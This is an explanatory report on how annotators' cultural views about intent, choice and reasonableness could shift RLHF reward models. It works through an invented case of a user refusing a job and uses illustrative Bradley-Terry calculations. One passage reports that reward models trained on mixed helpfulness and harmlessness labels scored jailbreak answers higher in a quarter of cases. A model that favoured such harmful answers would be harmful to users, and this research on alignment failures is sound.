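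This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the larger component does not involve intentions. It would be large if one society abhorred eating forbidden food and another hardly minded, even if neither cared whether the person did it on purpose. A better comparison is with how much the effect of intent varied between kinds of act, where the variance was 0.25. In a separate model, the variance for how this pattern differed between societies was 0.23. Both figures are close to the 0.26 for the overall cultural difference, so context appears to matter about as much as that difference, not twice as much.

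Other evidence suggests that the details of a case can change which group is harsher, so a developer who knows which group was more lenient in one case could guess wrongly about another. *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility* compares people of South Asian and North American background, and separates the immediate intention to perform an act from the more distant aim of causing its result. When the immediate intention was more prominent, South Asians held the person more responsible (an average rating of 4.25 against 3.52). When the distant aim was more prominent, North Americans gave the higher rating (4.61 against 4.10), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

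Barrett and Saxe also suggest that groups may agree that reasonable mistakes deserve forgiveness but disagree about which mistakes are reasonable. People who depend on scarce water may think nobody should add anything to it without being certain the substance is safe. They would then blame the man in the poisoning story for carelessness, even if they believed he meant no harm. Americans also disagree about this among themselves, and their courts have ruled both ways on whether it is negligent to omit a precaution that few people take.

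This matters less for the refused job than for the wrong bag, because refusing a job wrongs nobody. Suppose the user turned it down after misreading the salary. An annotator might find the error understandable or think that any sensible adult would have checked. Either way, the user needs to hear the correct figure if knowing it would make them want the job. Annotators' views about blame could still affect whether they prefer a gentle or a blunt correction. Whether they choose a correction at all depends more on whether they see a mistake, and most of these researchers measured that only to check that participants had understood the story.

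## Choice, preference and ideas of good judgment

The user who refused the job had earlier said that they wanted it. An annotator who believes that people should choose what they want will look for an explanation, and an obvious one is that the user made a mistake. An annotator who expects adults to choose with their parents in mind may not think the refusal needs explaining. Psychologists have studied this difference mostly by asking students about pens and shoes. Choosing these is very different from choosing a career, but the studies give some idea of what annotators in different countries might take for granted.

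### Choosing the pen you like

Economists commonly infer people's preferences from their choices. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide*, measured the two separately, with students in Mumbai and northern California. In the most realistic of their experiments, students rated five black gel pens on six questions, such as how much they liked the ink, and then picked one to keep. Of the 49 Americans, 84% took the pen they had rated highest, compared with 62% of the 60 Indians. An earlier experiment, which used pictures of everyday goods, found a smaller gap, with 73% for Americans and 63% for Indians.

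The Indian students did not simply have weaker preferences. When students rated 72 pictures twice, the Indians repeated their first rating 60% of the time and the Americans 63%. The Indians' ratings of the pens also varied more from pen to pen than the Americans' did. Modesty does not seem to explain the result either. Students might have felt that ten minutes' work did not entitle them to the most expensive pen, so the researchers asked 102 more Indian students to guess what each pen cost. After the researchers accounted for how much students liked each pen, these guesses did not help predict which pen a student chose.

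The Indian students rated items about as quickly as the Americans but took longer to choose one of four (4.3 seconds versus 3.8). To check that the Indian students weren't just slow at comparing several items, Savani and colleagues asked other Indian students either to choose a pair of shoes or to find the only pair without laces. Those who looked for the pair without laces were about a second faster. But that task is probably easier for anyone, and no Americans took part, so the check does little to explain the difference between the countries.

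Losing a choice also affected the two groups differently. In one experiment, students each chose a pen, but the experimenter told some of them that theirs was the last of its kind and replaced it with a different one. Americans given a replacement liked it less than other Americans liked the pen they had chosen, while Indians liked replacement and chosen pens equally.

### Two models of agency

Savani and colleagues explain these results with two "models of agency", which are shared ideas about how a good person acts. They take the models from earlier work by Markus and Kitayama.

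In the disjoint model, people act well when they act on their own preferences and goals, independently of others. In the conjoint model, people act well when they respond to their obligations and to what others expect of them, and their preferences depend partly on their relationships. Savani and colleagues think the disjoint model is widespread among middle-class North Americans and the conjoint model in India, though they stress that people everywhere live with more than one set of ideas.

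Under the conjoint model, a user who weighs a parent's objection to a job is doing what adults should do, whether or not the user gives in. Savani and colleagues quote Miller's view that people in collectivist cultures can have "a sense of freely acting to meet the perceived requirements of duty".

The pen results are weaker evidence for the two models than they first appear. If Indians pass over their favourite pen because they are thinking of other people, bringing other people into the experiment should change the link between liking and choosing. Savani and colleagues tried this in five further studies, for example by having a friend watch the student choose, and the link did not change. In another follow-up, Indians' choices depended more than Americans' on how practical an item was. A student may like the look of one pen but take another because it will last, without thinking about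 anybody else.

The practical pen also shows why these percentages do not measure mistakes. The researchers measured liking, which is only part of what people want. A student who passes over their favourite pen, as 16% of the Americans did, may be making a choice they would stand by later. Anyone who reads the results as showing that Indians make more mistakes is assuming, as the disjoint model does, that liking is the right basis for a choice.

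Savani and colleagues warn against extending their results to important decisions such as careers and marriage. They mention a 1995 survey that asked people whether they would marry someone who had every quality they wanted but whom they did not love. About half of the Indians said they would, compared with 5% of the Americans. Choosing a spouse is closer to refusing a job than choosing a pen is, although people may not act the way they say they would in a hypothetical question.

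### What other people approve of

Indians choose their favourites less often than Americans do, but *When Norms Loom Larger Than the Self* (Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2015) found no sign that this is because Indian society disapproves of following your own taste and American society approves of it. The researchers described a young professional called Rita to 98 Americans and 90 Indians. In one version Rita buys only what she likes, and in the other she also considers what is practical and how others would see her choices. Participants in both countries expected most people to think slightly less of Rita when she followed only her own taste (5.5 against 6.0 on a seven-point scale). Both scores are well above the middle of the scale, so "disapproval" would be too strong a word.

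The researchers then tested whether Indians respond more to the same norm. In each of three experiments, participants rated a series of items and then chose from small sets of them. Some of the participants met a reminder of other people's views:

- **Eyes:** a drawing of smiling and frowning eyes appeared on the screen after each choice.
- **Stated norm:** participants typed out a paragraph saying that their society disapproves of people who choose only by their own preferences. The comparison group typed out the opposite.
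- **Unusual values:** participants learned that their values were very unlike those of most people in their country, which tends to make people want to fit in. The comparison group learned that theirs were very similar.

The table shows how often participants chose an item to which they had given their highest rating.

| Reminder | Americans without it | Americans with it | Indians without it | Indians with it |
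|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 83% | 87% | 75% | 68% |
| Stated norm | 75% | 75% | 71% | 65% |
| Unusual values | 76% | 74% | 72% | 65% |

The reminders had no reliable effect on the Americans, but each one lowered the Indians' figure by six or seven points. The more than 1,200 participants in the last two experiments came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, so they probably resemble annotators more than Californian undergraduates do.

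The tests of whether the two countries responded differently gave p-values of 0.026, 0.035 and 0.037, which are reason for caution because all three are just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If a real difference were large enough for these experiments to detect reliably, at least one p-value would probably have been much smaller. A preregistered replication would help.

If the difference is real, a developer's written guidelines might influence some annotators more than others, since guidelines also tell people what somebody approves of. But these experiments studied how people choose for themselves, whereas an annotator judges someone else's choice. A person who would have given up the job for their own parents might wish the user had more courage.

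The Indian results also don't extend to Asia as a whole. In *Do You Always Choose What You Like*, Uchida, Savani and colleagues (2017) ran almost the same experiment with 51 students in Japan and 42 in New York, with and without drawings of faces. Without the faces, the Japanese chose their favourites less consistently than the Americans. With the faces, they became more consistent and the gap disappeared. Uchida and colleagues suggest that a social setting makes Japanese people more aware of their own preferences, whereas it makes Indians more aware of what others expect. Neither experiment included both Indian and Japanese students, so this comparison relies on two small studies done years apart. Still, it gives developers good reason to worry about treating "Asian annotators" as one group.

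*To Accept One's Fate or Be Its Master*, an article on culture and choice at work, describes an experiment in which European American children were more motivated when they chose for themselves, and Asian American children when their mother chose for them. The article also cites work suggesting that well-meant advice from close relatives can feel like an imposition to some people and like support to others. An annotator's experience of such advice could affect whether they read "my parents object" as pressure or help. The experiment differs from the user's case, though, because the mothers made a choice for their children rather than objecting to a plan.

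### Whether there was a choice at all

An annotator may not think of the refusal as a choice. *What counts as a choice* (Savani, Markus and colleagues, 2010) found that Americans were more likely than Indians to describe the same behaviour as a choice. Savani's doctoral thesis on the same research, *Cultural variation in choice and its consequences* (2010), found that Americans reported making more choices in a day than Indians did, and counted more choices in a video of a man spending time in his flat. The video task is closer to annotation than the pen experiments are, because the participants were interpreting somebody else's behaviour.

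Two of Savani's other results could support opposite predictions about whether Indian annotators would see refusing the job as a choice. The refusal is both an important decision and a response to the user's parents. Important decisions widened the gap, because Americans were even more likely to see them as choices and Indians even less likely. But Indians were more likely to see an action as a choice when it was a response to other people, while this made no difference to Americans.

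People with the same options can disagree about whether they have a choice. The review *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (2019) notes that when researchers presented everyone with a single option, some people still felt that they had a choice.

Annotators who see a choice may respect it, and so prefer Response B, the letter of refusal, but the evidence suggests that they could also become more critical. Savani's thesis reports that Americans who had been led to see another person's actions as choices were more inclined to blame victims of misfortune for choosing badly. Savani, Stephens and Markus (2011), in *The unanticipated interpersonal and societal consequences of choice*, found that thinking about choice also reduced empathy for disadvantaged people among Americans, but not among Indians. One reason may be that, as *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility*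 points out, calling an action a choice implies that the person was trying to bring about a particular outcome. If the outcome is bad, the observer may conclude that the person judged badly.

Developers could test this cheaply by asking some annotators whether the user "made a good choice" and others whether the user "did the right thing". They could then check whether the wording changes how often annotators of each nationality report a mistake.

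### Rational people and reasonable people

Annotators could agree that the user made a choice, and agree on what the user wanted, but still disagree about whether the decision was good. In economics, a rational person chooses whatever best satisfies their preferences. Lawyers more often ask what a reasonable person would do, which brings in other people's interests and the details of the case. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) investigated whether people without training in economics or law make the same distinction.

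People distinguish between being rational and being reasonable, at least in North America. Participants tended to mention logic and control over emotions when describing a rational person, but more often called a reasonable person fair, honest or kind. The researchers also looked at the nouns that follow the two words in more than five billion words of online news. Of the most frequent nouns after "reasonable", 40% concerned other people or particular circumstances (for example, "precaution"), compared with 4% after "rational". They found similar patterns in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts.

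Participants also expected reasonable and rational people to act differently with money. In the Dictator Game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. Participants expected a reasonable player to give between 7% and 20% more than a rational one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or betray the other, and each earns more by betraying, whatever the other does. Of 387 participants, 78% thought a reasonable person would cooperate, but 49% thought a rational person would.

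Participants thought it reasonable, though not kind, for a player to stop cooperating with someone who had just betrayed them. By that standard of reasonableness, an annotator could approve of the refusal if the parents had always supported the user, but disapprove if they had repeatedly sabotaged the user's plans.

Grossmann and colleagues conclude that people who depart from economists' models may not be making errors, because they may be trying to be reasonable instead of rational. A theory of irrationality that took its list of errors from economics would therefore include some behaviour that many people consider good judgment. On the refused job, an annotator who asks whether the user got what they wanted may choose Response A, which helps the user reconsider, while one who asks whether the user dealt fairly with everyone involved may choose Response B. Each could call their choice the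 more sensible response.

The Pakistani participants were bank employees, street merchants, and villagers who lived mainly by barter. Across all three groups, the roughly 600 participants expected a reasonable player to give more in the Dictator Game than a rational player. The difference was largest among the villagers and merchants, and it was not statistically reliable among the bank employees (p = 0.075). More educated participants distinguished less between the two kinds of player. Since annotators tend to be well educated, a developer who hired them in Pakistan might find a weaker distinction than the country as a whole would show.

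People also seem to choose between the standards depending on the situation. When participants imagined needing someone to act for them in a negotiation or dispute, they tended to prefer a rational representative for themselves and a reasonable one for the other side. An assistant acts for its user, so an annotator who sees it as the user's representative might want it to pursue the task more firmly than the annotator would in the user's place.

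A later paper, *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025), tested whether "reasonable" is just a polite word for emotional or intuitive. Participants saw both rational and reasonable judgment as careful thinking. They preferred rational judgment for problems with clear rules, and reasonable judgment for problems that require weighing things with no common measure, such as a salary and a parent's trust. Most participants were English speakers in Western countries. A sample of 697 Mandarin speakers took part in only one study, which was about sorting objects.

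If this holds for annotation, most annotators would judge the refused job by whether it was reasonable. Whether they mean the same thing by "reasonable" would then matter a good deal.

### The same idea with different numbers

Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, asked 2,351 people in ten countries about 33 everyday quantities, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. They randomly assigned each participant to estimate the average amount, the ideal amount or the legally reasonable amount, and compared the three groups' median answers.

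In nine of the countries, the reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, for 85% to 100% of the questions, depending on the country. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people use "reasonable" similarly across languages, combining what people usually do with what they ought to do.

The same rule can still produce quite different standards, as these median answers show.

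| Question | Country | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a doctor is late | Brazil | 27.5 | 15 | 10 |
| | Lithuania | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for trial | Germany | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| | Lithuania | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Hours' notice before a landlord enters | Germany | 36 | 48 | 55 |
| | United States | 24 | 24 | 24 |

A doctor who is ten minutes late is within the reasonable limit in the Brazilian sample but well outside it in the Lithuanian one. Tobia and colleagues picked these examples to show how far the answers can diverge, and warn against reading them as national attitudes. They recruited through paid panels in some countries and through personal contacts or course credit in others, and translation changed the meaning of some questions. Comparisons within each country are much safer, and the evidence for the shared rule comes from them.

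India was the exception. The reasonable amount there fell between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, for only 30% of the questions, about what chance would produce. Indians may understand the word "reasonable" differently, but other answers from the same sample suggest a problem with the data. The median estimate of the *ideal* percentage of schoolchildren who suffer bullying was higher than the estimate of the average percentage. Indians are unlikely to want more bullying, so some participants may have misread the questions or hurried through them. The result is therefore weak evidence about Indian ideas of reasonableness, which is unfortunate because many AI trainers work in India.

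The linguist Anna Wierzbicka (2003), in *'Reasonable man' and 'reasonable doubt'*, traces the modern English idea of reasonableness to John Locke and the British Enlightenment, and treats it as part of English-speaking culture. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tobia and colleagues, because people in Poland and Colombia could combine the usual with the ideal when they estimate a quantity, even if the English word carries associations that its translations lack. An annotator who learned English as a second language might apply a guideline about "reasonable requests" without those associations.

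Nobody was asked about parents and jobs, but the shared rule suggests how annotators could disagree about them. Suppose two annotators both judge the refusal by combining what adults usually do with what they think adults should do. One lives where people rarely take a job against their parents' wishes, and the other where people rarely mention a job offer to their parents before signing the contract. The first could find the refusal reasonable and the second strange, even though both apply the same rule. A developer would not remove the disagreement by telling them to "judge whether the decision was reasonable".

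### A good self underneath

People often talk as if everyone had a true self that their behaviour may not express. An annotator who thinks this way might call the refusal a mistake because it "isn't who they really are". This idea sounds like a product of Western individualism, so De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues looked for it in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia (*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, 2018).

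Their participants read about twelve people who had changed. Some had become morally better, some worse, and others had only changed their tastes. In one story, Omar used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect. Other participants read the story in reverse. Participants then said whether the change came from Omar's true self, from a "surface self" that he had learned from society, or from neither.

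De Freitas and colleagues found that participants in all four countries were more likely to attribute good changes to the true self than bad ones. Americans attributed an average of 2.5 out of four good changes to the true self, Russians 2.2, Singaporeans 1.8 and Colombians 1.7. The gap between good and bad changes did not differ reliably between countries, though this doesn't prove that it is the same everywhere. The researchers excluded 161 of their 712 participants for failing an attention check, including 40% of the participants in Singapore.

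Even people with a low opinion of humanity hold this belief. In a separate American study, people with a more negative view of others were more likely to predict that a reformed character would go back to bad behaviour, but even the most negative still thought the good behaviour was truer to who the person was.

Another of the American experiments is about weakness of will, which is a kind of mistake. John, a professional assassin, is torn between the money and his feeling that killing is wrong. In one version, he decides to look for a peaceful job, but the next day the money tempts him into another killing. In the other, he decides to carry on killing, but the next day he gives in to his conscience and looks for a peaceful job. Both are lapses of will because John acts against his own considered decision, but participants were much more willing to call it weakness of will when he gave in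 to the money than when he gave in to his conscience.

So their own view of what was right affected whether they saw a lapse. De Freitas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants read about a man who believes homosexuality is wrong but wants to sleep with men. Liberals were more likely to say that the desire belonged to his true self, and conservatives were more likely to say that the belief did. If the man acted on his desire, a liberal might conclude that he had finally done what he really wanted, while a conservative might conclude that he had given in to temptation.

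This last step is an inference, since the experiment asked about the man's true self, not whether he would be making a mistake. But it fits the result with the assassin, and it suggests that a shared belief in a good true self would not lead people to agree on which acts are mistakes. Annotators who assume that everyone is good underneath, but disagree about what is good, could label different acts as mistakes for the same reason. The liberals and conservatives in the experiment were all Americans, so a developer could meet this problem even if all its annotators came from one country.

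People in different countries also seem to agree that the true self is a good guide to decisions. In *True-self-as-guide lay theory endorsement across five countries*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked 654 people in the United States, China, India, Singapore and South Korea whether the best way to make a decision is to follow who you really are, and agreement was high in all five countries. Agreement depended less on whether participants were individualist or collectivist than on whether they saw people as equals or as members of a hierarchy.

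Indians can believe in following their true selves and still often leave their favourite pen behind. Perhaps few people think that liking a particular pen is part of who they really are. Someone could also see their duties to their family as a larger part of their true self than any of their tastes, and would then be following it by putting those duties first. Kim and colleagues asked whether people should follow the true self, not what people think it contains.

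Two annotators could therefore both want an assistant to help the user be true to themselves, but disagree about whether the user's ambition or devotion to their parents better reflects who the user is. To find out why, a developer would have to ask each annotator which of those wants they think is better.

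## How an annotator pool could tilt a reward model

A tilt is a shift in a reward model's scores caused by how its annotators explain behaviour. Nobody appears to have measured one directly, so this example uses invented numbers. It shows how the choice of annotators could determine whether Response A, which helps the user reconsider, scores higher than Response B, the letter of refusal.

### Two invented pools

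In Pool 30, 30% of annotators read the refusal as a mistake, while in Pool 70, 70% do. Annotators in both pools choose A 90% of the time if they see a mistake and 10% of the time if they see a genuine preference. If m is the proportion who see a mistake, then:

share choosing A = 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m)

This gives 34% for Pool 30 and 66% for Pool 70.

If a developer collects 90% of the labels from Pool 30 and 10% from Pool 70, 37.2% of the labels will favour A. If the developer reverses the proportions, 62.8% will. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting value for A's score minus B's is ln(0.372 / 0.628), or about −0.52, in the first case and +0.52 in the second. The reward model therefore favours B in the first case and A in the second, even though the user, the responses and the instructions are the same.

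The last stage of training can exaggerate this difference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for the best assistant a developer could train from a set of scores. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one. The table applies it to an assistant that can write only A or B and starts equally likely to write either.

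| Labels from Pool 30 | Labels favouring A | Score gap (A − B) | Assistant writes A (β = 1) | Assistant writes A (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37.2% | −0.52 | 37.2% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 62.8% | +0.52 | 62.8% | 99.5% |

When β is 1, the assistant gives each answer as often as the annotators preferred it, but when β is 0.1, it nearly always gives the majority's choice. A real assistant can write many other answers, and training may stop well short of this optimum, so the last column shows what is possible rather than what to expect.

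The favoured response changes only because A and B are otherwise equally good. Suppose all the annotators also thought B was better written, and this added a full point to B's score. If the scores simply add, B would stay ahead even with a tilt of 0.52 towards A. A tilt therefore matters most when the responses are close in every other respect.

### The same labels for different reasons

Pool 70 chooses A 66% of the time, but Pool 30 could produce the same figure if its annotators were more willing to intervene, so a developer can't conclude from that figure alone that a pool's annotators see a lot of mistakes. Some annotators might think an assistant should always check before helping with a decision that is hard to undo, even if it looks like a genuine preference. If those in Pool 30 who see a preference choose A about 55.7% of the time, the pool's overall share is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.557,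 or 66%.

More extreme pools fit as well:

| Annotators who see a mistake | Choose A if they see a mistake | Choose A if they see a preference | Labels favouring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| 30% | 90% | 55.7% | 66% |
| 100% | 66% | n/a | 66% |
| 0% | n/a | 66% | 66% |

In the third row, every annotator thinks the user is making a mistake, but a third still choose to help write the letter. In the last row, nobody sees a mistake, and most choose A for another reason, perhaps because it looks more thorough. The developer can't work out three numbers from one, much as someone observing a person's behaviour can't separate what the person wants from how they plan. Collecting more comparisons would only measure the 66% more precisely.

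What the developer should do depends on why annotators' choices differ. An instruction about when to question a user's decision could help if some annotators are more willing to intervene than others, but it would not settle whether this user has made a mistake. Developers need evidence besides the choices to tell which problem they have, such as annotators' answers to a direct question about the user.

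Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a related result about anonymous labels. In their model, an annotator may prefer A, prefer B or have no preference, and those with no preference flip a fair coin when forced to choose. Only the margin between the responses can then be recovered from the labels, and it is 32 percentage points when 66% choose A. In that case, anywhere from none to 68% of the labels could be coin flips. At 68%, half the flips would land on A and the remaining 32% of annotators would all prefer A.

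Saravanan and colleagues show that letting annotators abstain would reveal how many have no preference, and that asking the same people twice would reveal how much of the disagreement lasts. Neither method directly measures whether an annotator thought the user had made a mistake.

### What happens to differences that nobody records

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive. Its examples include the annotator's identity, lapses in reasoning and different interpretations of the instructions. An annotator's view of why the user refused the job is also hidden context.

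The standard method combines annotators' choices as if they all came from one person with somewhat unreliable judgment. This loses information about how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Poorer students then miss information they badly need, while the majority save a little time.

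The same could happen with the refused job. Suppose the 30% who see a mistake think A is better by 10 points, because the user could lose a career. The other 70% think B is better by one point, because A wastes the user's time. On average, A is better by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1, or 2.3 points. But if everyone picks the response they prefer, B wins 70% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone. They also warn that following the average isn't always wise, because it can give a lot of power to the people with the most extreme preferences.

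When there are more than two responses, the standard method ranks them by how often each beats the others on average, a voting rule called the Borda count. The ranking can then depend on which responses the developer included. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups of annotators and three responses. One group likes the first response best, and the other likes the second best. When the third response's share of the data rises from 2% to 4%, the top-ranked response changes from the second to the first, even though the annotators' preferences stay the same. So if two reward models rank the same two responses differently, the developers may have hired different annotators, or they may just have compared those responses with different alternatives.

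Pooling can also favour a compromise that no annotator prefers. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes it hot. A model trained on their combined choices, without knowing who made which, learned to serve lukewarm coffee. Similarly, when one simulated annotator liked short sentences and the other long ones, the trained language model wrote many of medium length.

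For the refused job, a compromise might be to write the refusal letter and then ask whether the user is sure. This could be a better compromise than lukewarm coffee, because the assistant doesn't know what the user wants and one question takes little time to answer. The danger is that the mix of annotators would lead the reward model to favour the compromise even for a user who had made it clear that the question was unwelcome.

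Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real labels. Anthropic had asked annotators to choose the more helpful response in one part of a dataset and the more harmless response in the other. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, and the model trained on harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time. The model trained on both, with no indication of which standard applied to which label, did so 25.1% of the time.

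This is good evidence that a reward model can end up between two groups of labels when it can't tell them apart. But the two groups of annotators had different instructions, which probably made their choices differ more than nationality would if everyone had the same instructions.

### Confident scores on disputed cases

Many developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before training, which makes disputed cases harder to recognise by their small score gaps. The gap should be smaller if 37% of annotators choose A than if 5% do, but a majority vote gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous choice. If three annotators judge each pair and each has a 37.2% chance of choosing A, the majority will choose A only 31.2% of the time. The gap then grows from −0.52 to −0.79, and it would keep growing with larger panels.

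Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how confident reward models are when annotators disagree. They used two datasets that kept each annotator's label: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. For each dataset, they trained one model on majority votes and another on all the individual labels. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it favoured.

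| Annotators' labels | MultiPref, majority votes | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority votes | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strongly disagreed | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

On MultiPref, the models were about as confident when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, they were slightly less confident. The last row covers only 74 pairs from MultiPref and 69 from HelpSteer2, so its small differences may be due to chance.

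Majority voting is at most part of the explanation, because keeping every label lowered the models' confidence but did little to improve their detection of disputed pairs. One likely reason is that a reward model has to score new pairs from the text alone. If longer answers usually win, it may learn to score them much higher, even though people often disagree about length. Zhang and colleagues found that the amount of detail contributed to about four in ten of the disagreements they examined. Similarly, a reward model might learn that answers questioning a user's plans usually win, and score A far above B even though annotators would be divided about the refused job.

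Zhang and colleagues had more success detecting disputed pairs with models that predict a range of scores for each response. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their best models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models scored slightly below 0.5. Even the best models would still miss many disputes.

### What annotators expect of the assistant

Annotators may also choose a response based on how they expect the assistant to act on what it learns. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but someone who expects the car to swerve has good reason to teach it to go inland.

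Dandekar and colleagues tested this with videos from a driving simulator. Some participants first watched the car drive well, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. Participants who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the more cautious. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. They also analysed only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, and neither group differed reliably from a third group that saw no introductory video.

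Annotators' expectations of AI assistants could also matter for the refused job. Two annotators might agree that the user is making a mistake, but one trusts assistants to raise doubts tactfully and chooses A, while the other has seen them lecture people and chooses B. A wary annotator might consider either response safer, since A keeps the job open and B avoids meddling in a family matter. If annotators in two countries had different experiences of AI, their labels could differ for this reason alone, which would look like a tilt even though it had nothing to do with how they explain behaviour.

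### When the tilt would be small

Pool 30 and Pool 70 are much further apart than the available evidence justifies. If their views follow bell curves, the averages are about one standard deviation apart (d = 1.05). When Norenzayan and colleagues asked Korean and American students whether situations are more powerful than personality, d was only about 0.3. If two pools differed by the same amount in how readily they saw mistakes, which the study did not measure, about 44% of one pool and 56% of the other would see a mistake. The score gaps in the two mixtures would then be −0.15 and +0.15 instead of −0.52 and +0.52. An assistant trained with β at 0.1 could still write A 18% of the time in one case and 82% in the other, but a modest difference in quality between the responses would easily outweigh the tilt.

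The closest measurements of real pools also suggest modest effects. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of AI responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained models on different groups' ratings. Emotional awareness differed by 5.0 percentage points between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, and by 4.7 points between those trained on White and Black participants' ratings. Toxicity differed by 3.4 points between models trained on women's and men's ratings. The researchers included country in their analysis of the ratings but list no effect of it among their main results. However, their prompts concerned gender, and none of the rating questions was about whether a user had made a mistake.

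Detailed instructions could shrink the tilt further. Suppose a developer tells annotators to help with a user's decision unless the request contains a factual error. If those who see a mistake now choose A 20% of the time instead of 90%, Pool 30 chooses it 13% of the time and Pool 70 chooses it 17% of the time. Both pools favour B, so it hardly matters which one the developer hires. Whoever wrote the instruction has then decided for the annotators what counts as a mistake.

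Vaguer instructions leave more to the annotator's judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Definitions may not remove such differences. Ali and colleagues defined all five of their rating categories for participants, who still disagreed in 85% of cases. That figure exaggerates the disagreement because it counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale.

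Developers can also ask annotators to discuss their disagreements. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models judge research reports, three annotators with doctorates ranked each set of reports. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the researchers discarded the cases still in dispute. Discussion is less certain to correct a tilt than to reduce disagreement, because three people from Pool 70 might settle on their pool's usual view. Discarding disputed cases would keep their labels out of the training data, but the reward model would still have to score responses to similar requests from users.

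Annotators have less need to interpret the user when a task has an answer that someone can check. If the user refused the job after misreading the salary, the offer letter shows the actual salary. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that preference labels may become less important as developers rely more on checkable answers, but note that these labels remain central to safety training and personalisation. Requests like the one about the refused job would be among the last to benefit from the shift to checkable answers.

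Annotators with no settled view of such cases would also tilt the reward model only slightly. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. If half the labels for the refused job were random, the gap of −0.52 would shrink to −0.26. But inconsistent annotators can also lean in one direction. In a dataset of harmful prompts, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent ones.

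Finally, a reward model usually starts as a language model that has learned much about people from its training text. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that models' judgments stayed far from those of one demographic group even though it was the largest in the annotator pool, with 169 people. Models from different organisations showed almost the same pattern, so the researchers suspected a common cause in earlier training. If they are right, changing the annotators may move a reward model less than the arithmetic suggests, and would do little to correct any one-sided view of human error the model already has.

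### Why the direction is unknown

It is tempting to predict that East Asian annotators would favour B, because they give more weight to circumstances, or that Americans would, because they respect individual choice. The psychology doesn't support either prediction, because either kind of explanation can lead to either response:

| What the annotator thinks | Explanation | Reading | Likely choice |
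|---|---|---|---|
| The parents frightened the user into refusing | Situational | Mistake | A |
| The parents need the user nearby, and the user wants to help them | Situational | Genuine preference | B |
| The user is timid and will regret this | Dispositional | Mistake | A |
| The user has always put family first | Dispositional | Genuine preference | B |

An Indian annotator might think an adult should consider their parents' wishes, and also think that these parents are asking too much. The studies of choice also don't settle how an annotator will judge the user's refusal, since one who sees it as a choice might respect it or blame the user for choosing badly. A developer would need to know how common each of these thoughts is in a pool.

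The direction of the tilt could also change from one request to another. Annotators who favour B when a user gives up a job for their parents might favour A when a user leaves the family business for a job elsewhere. Averaged over both requests, their labels could show no tilt, even though the reward model favoured urging one user to reconsider and helping the other go ahead.

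## What tests of reward models and language models show

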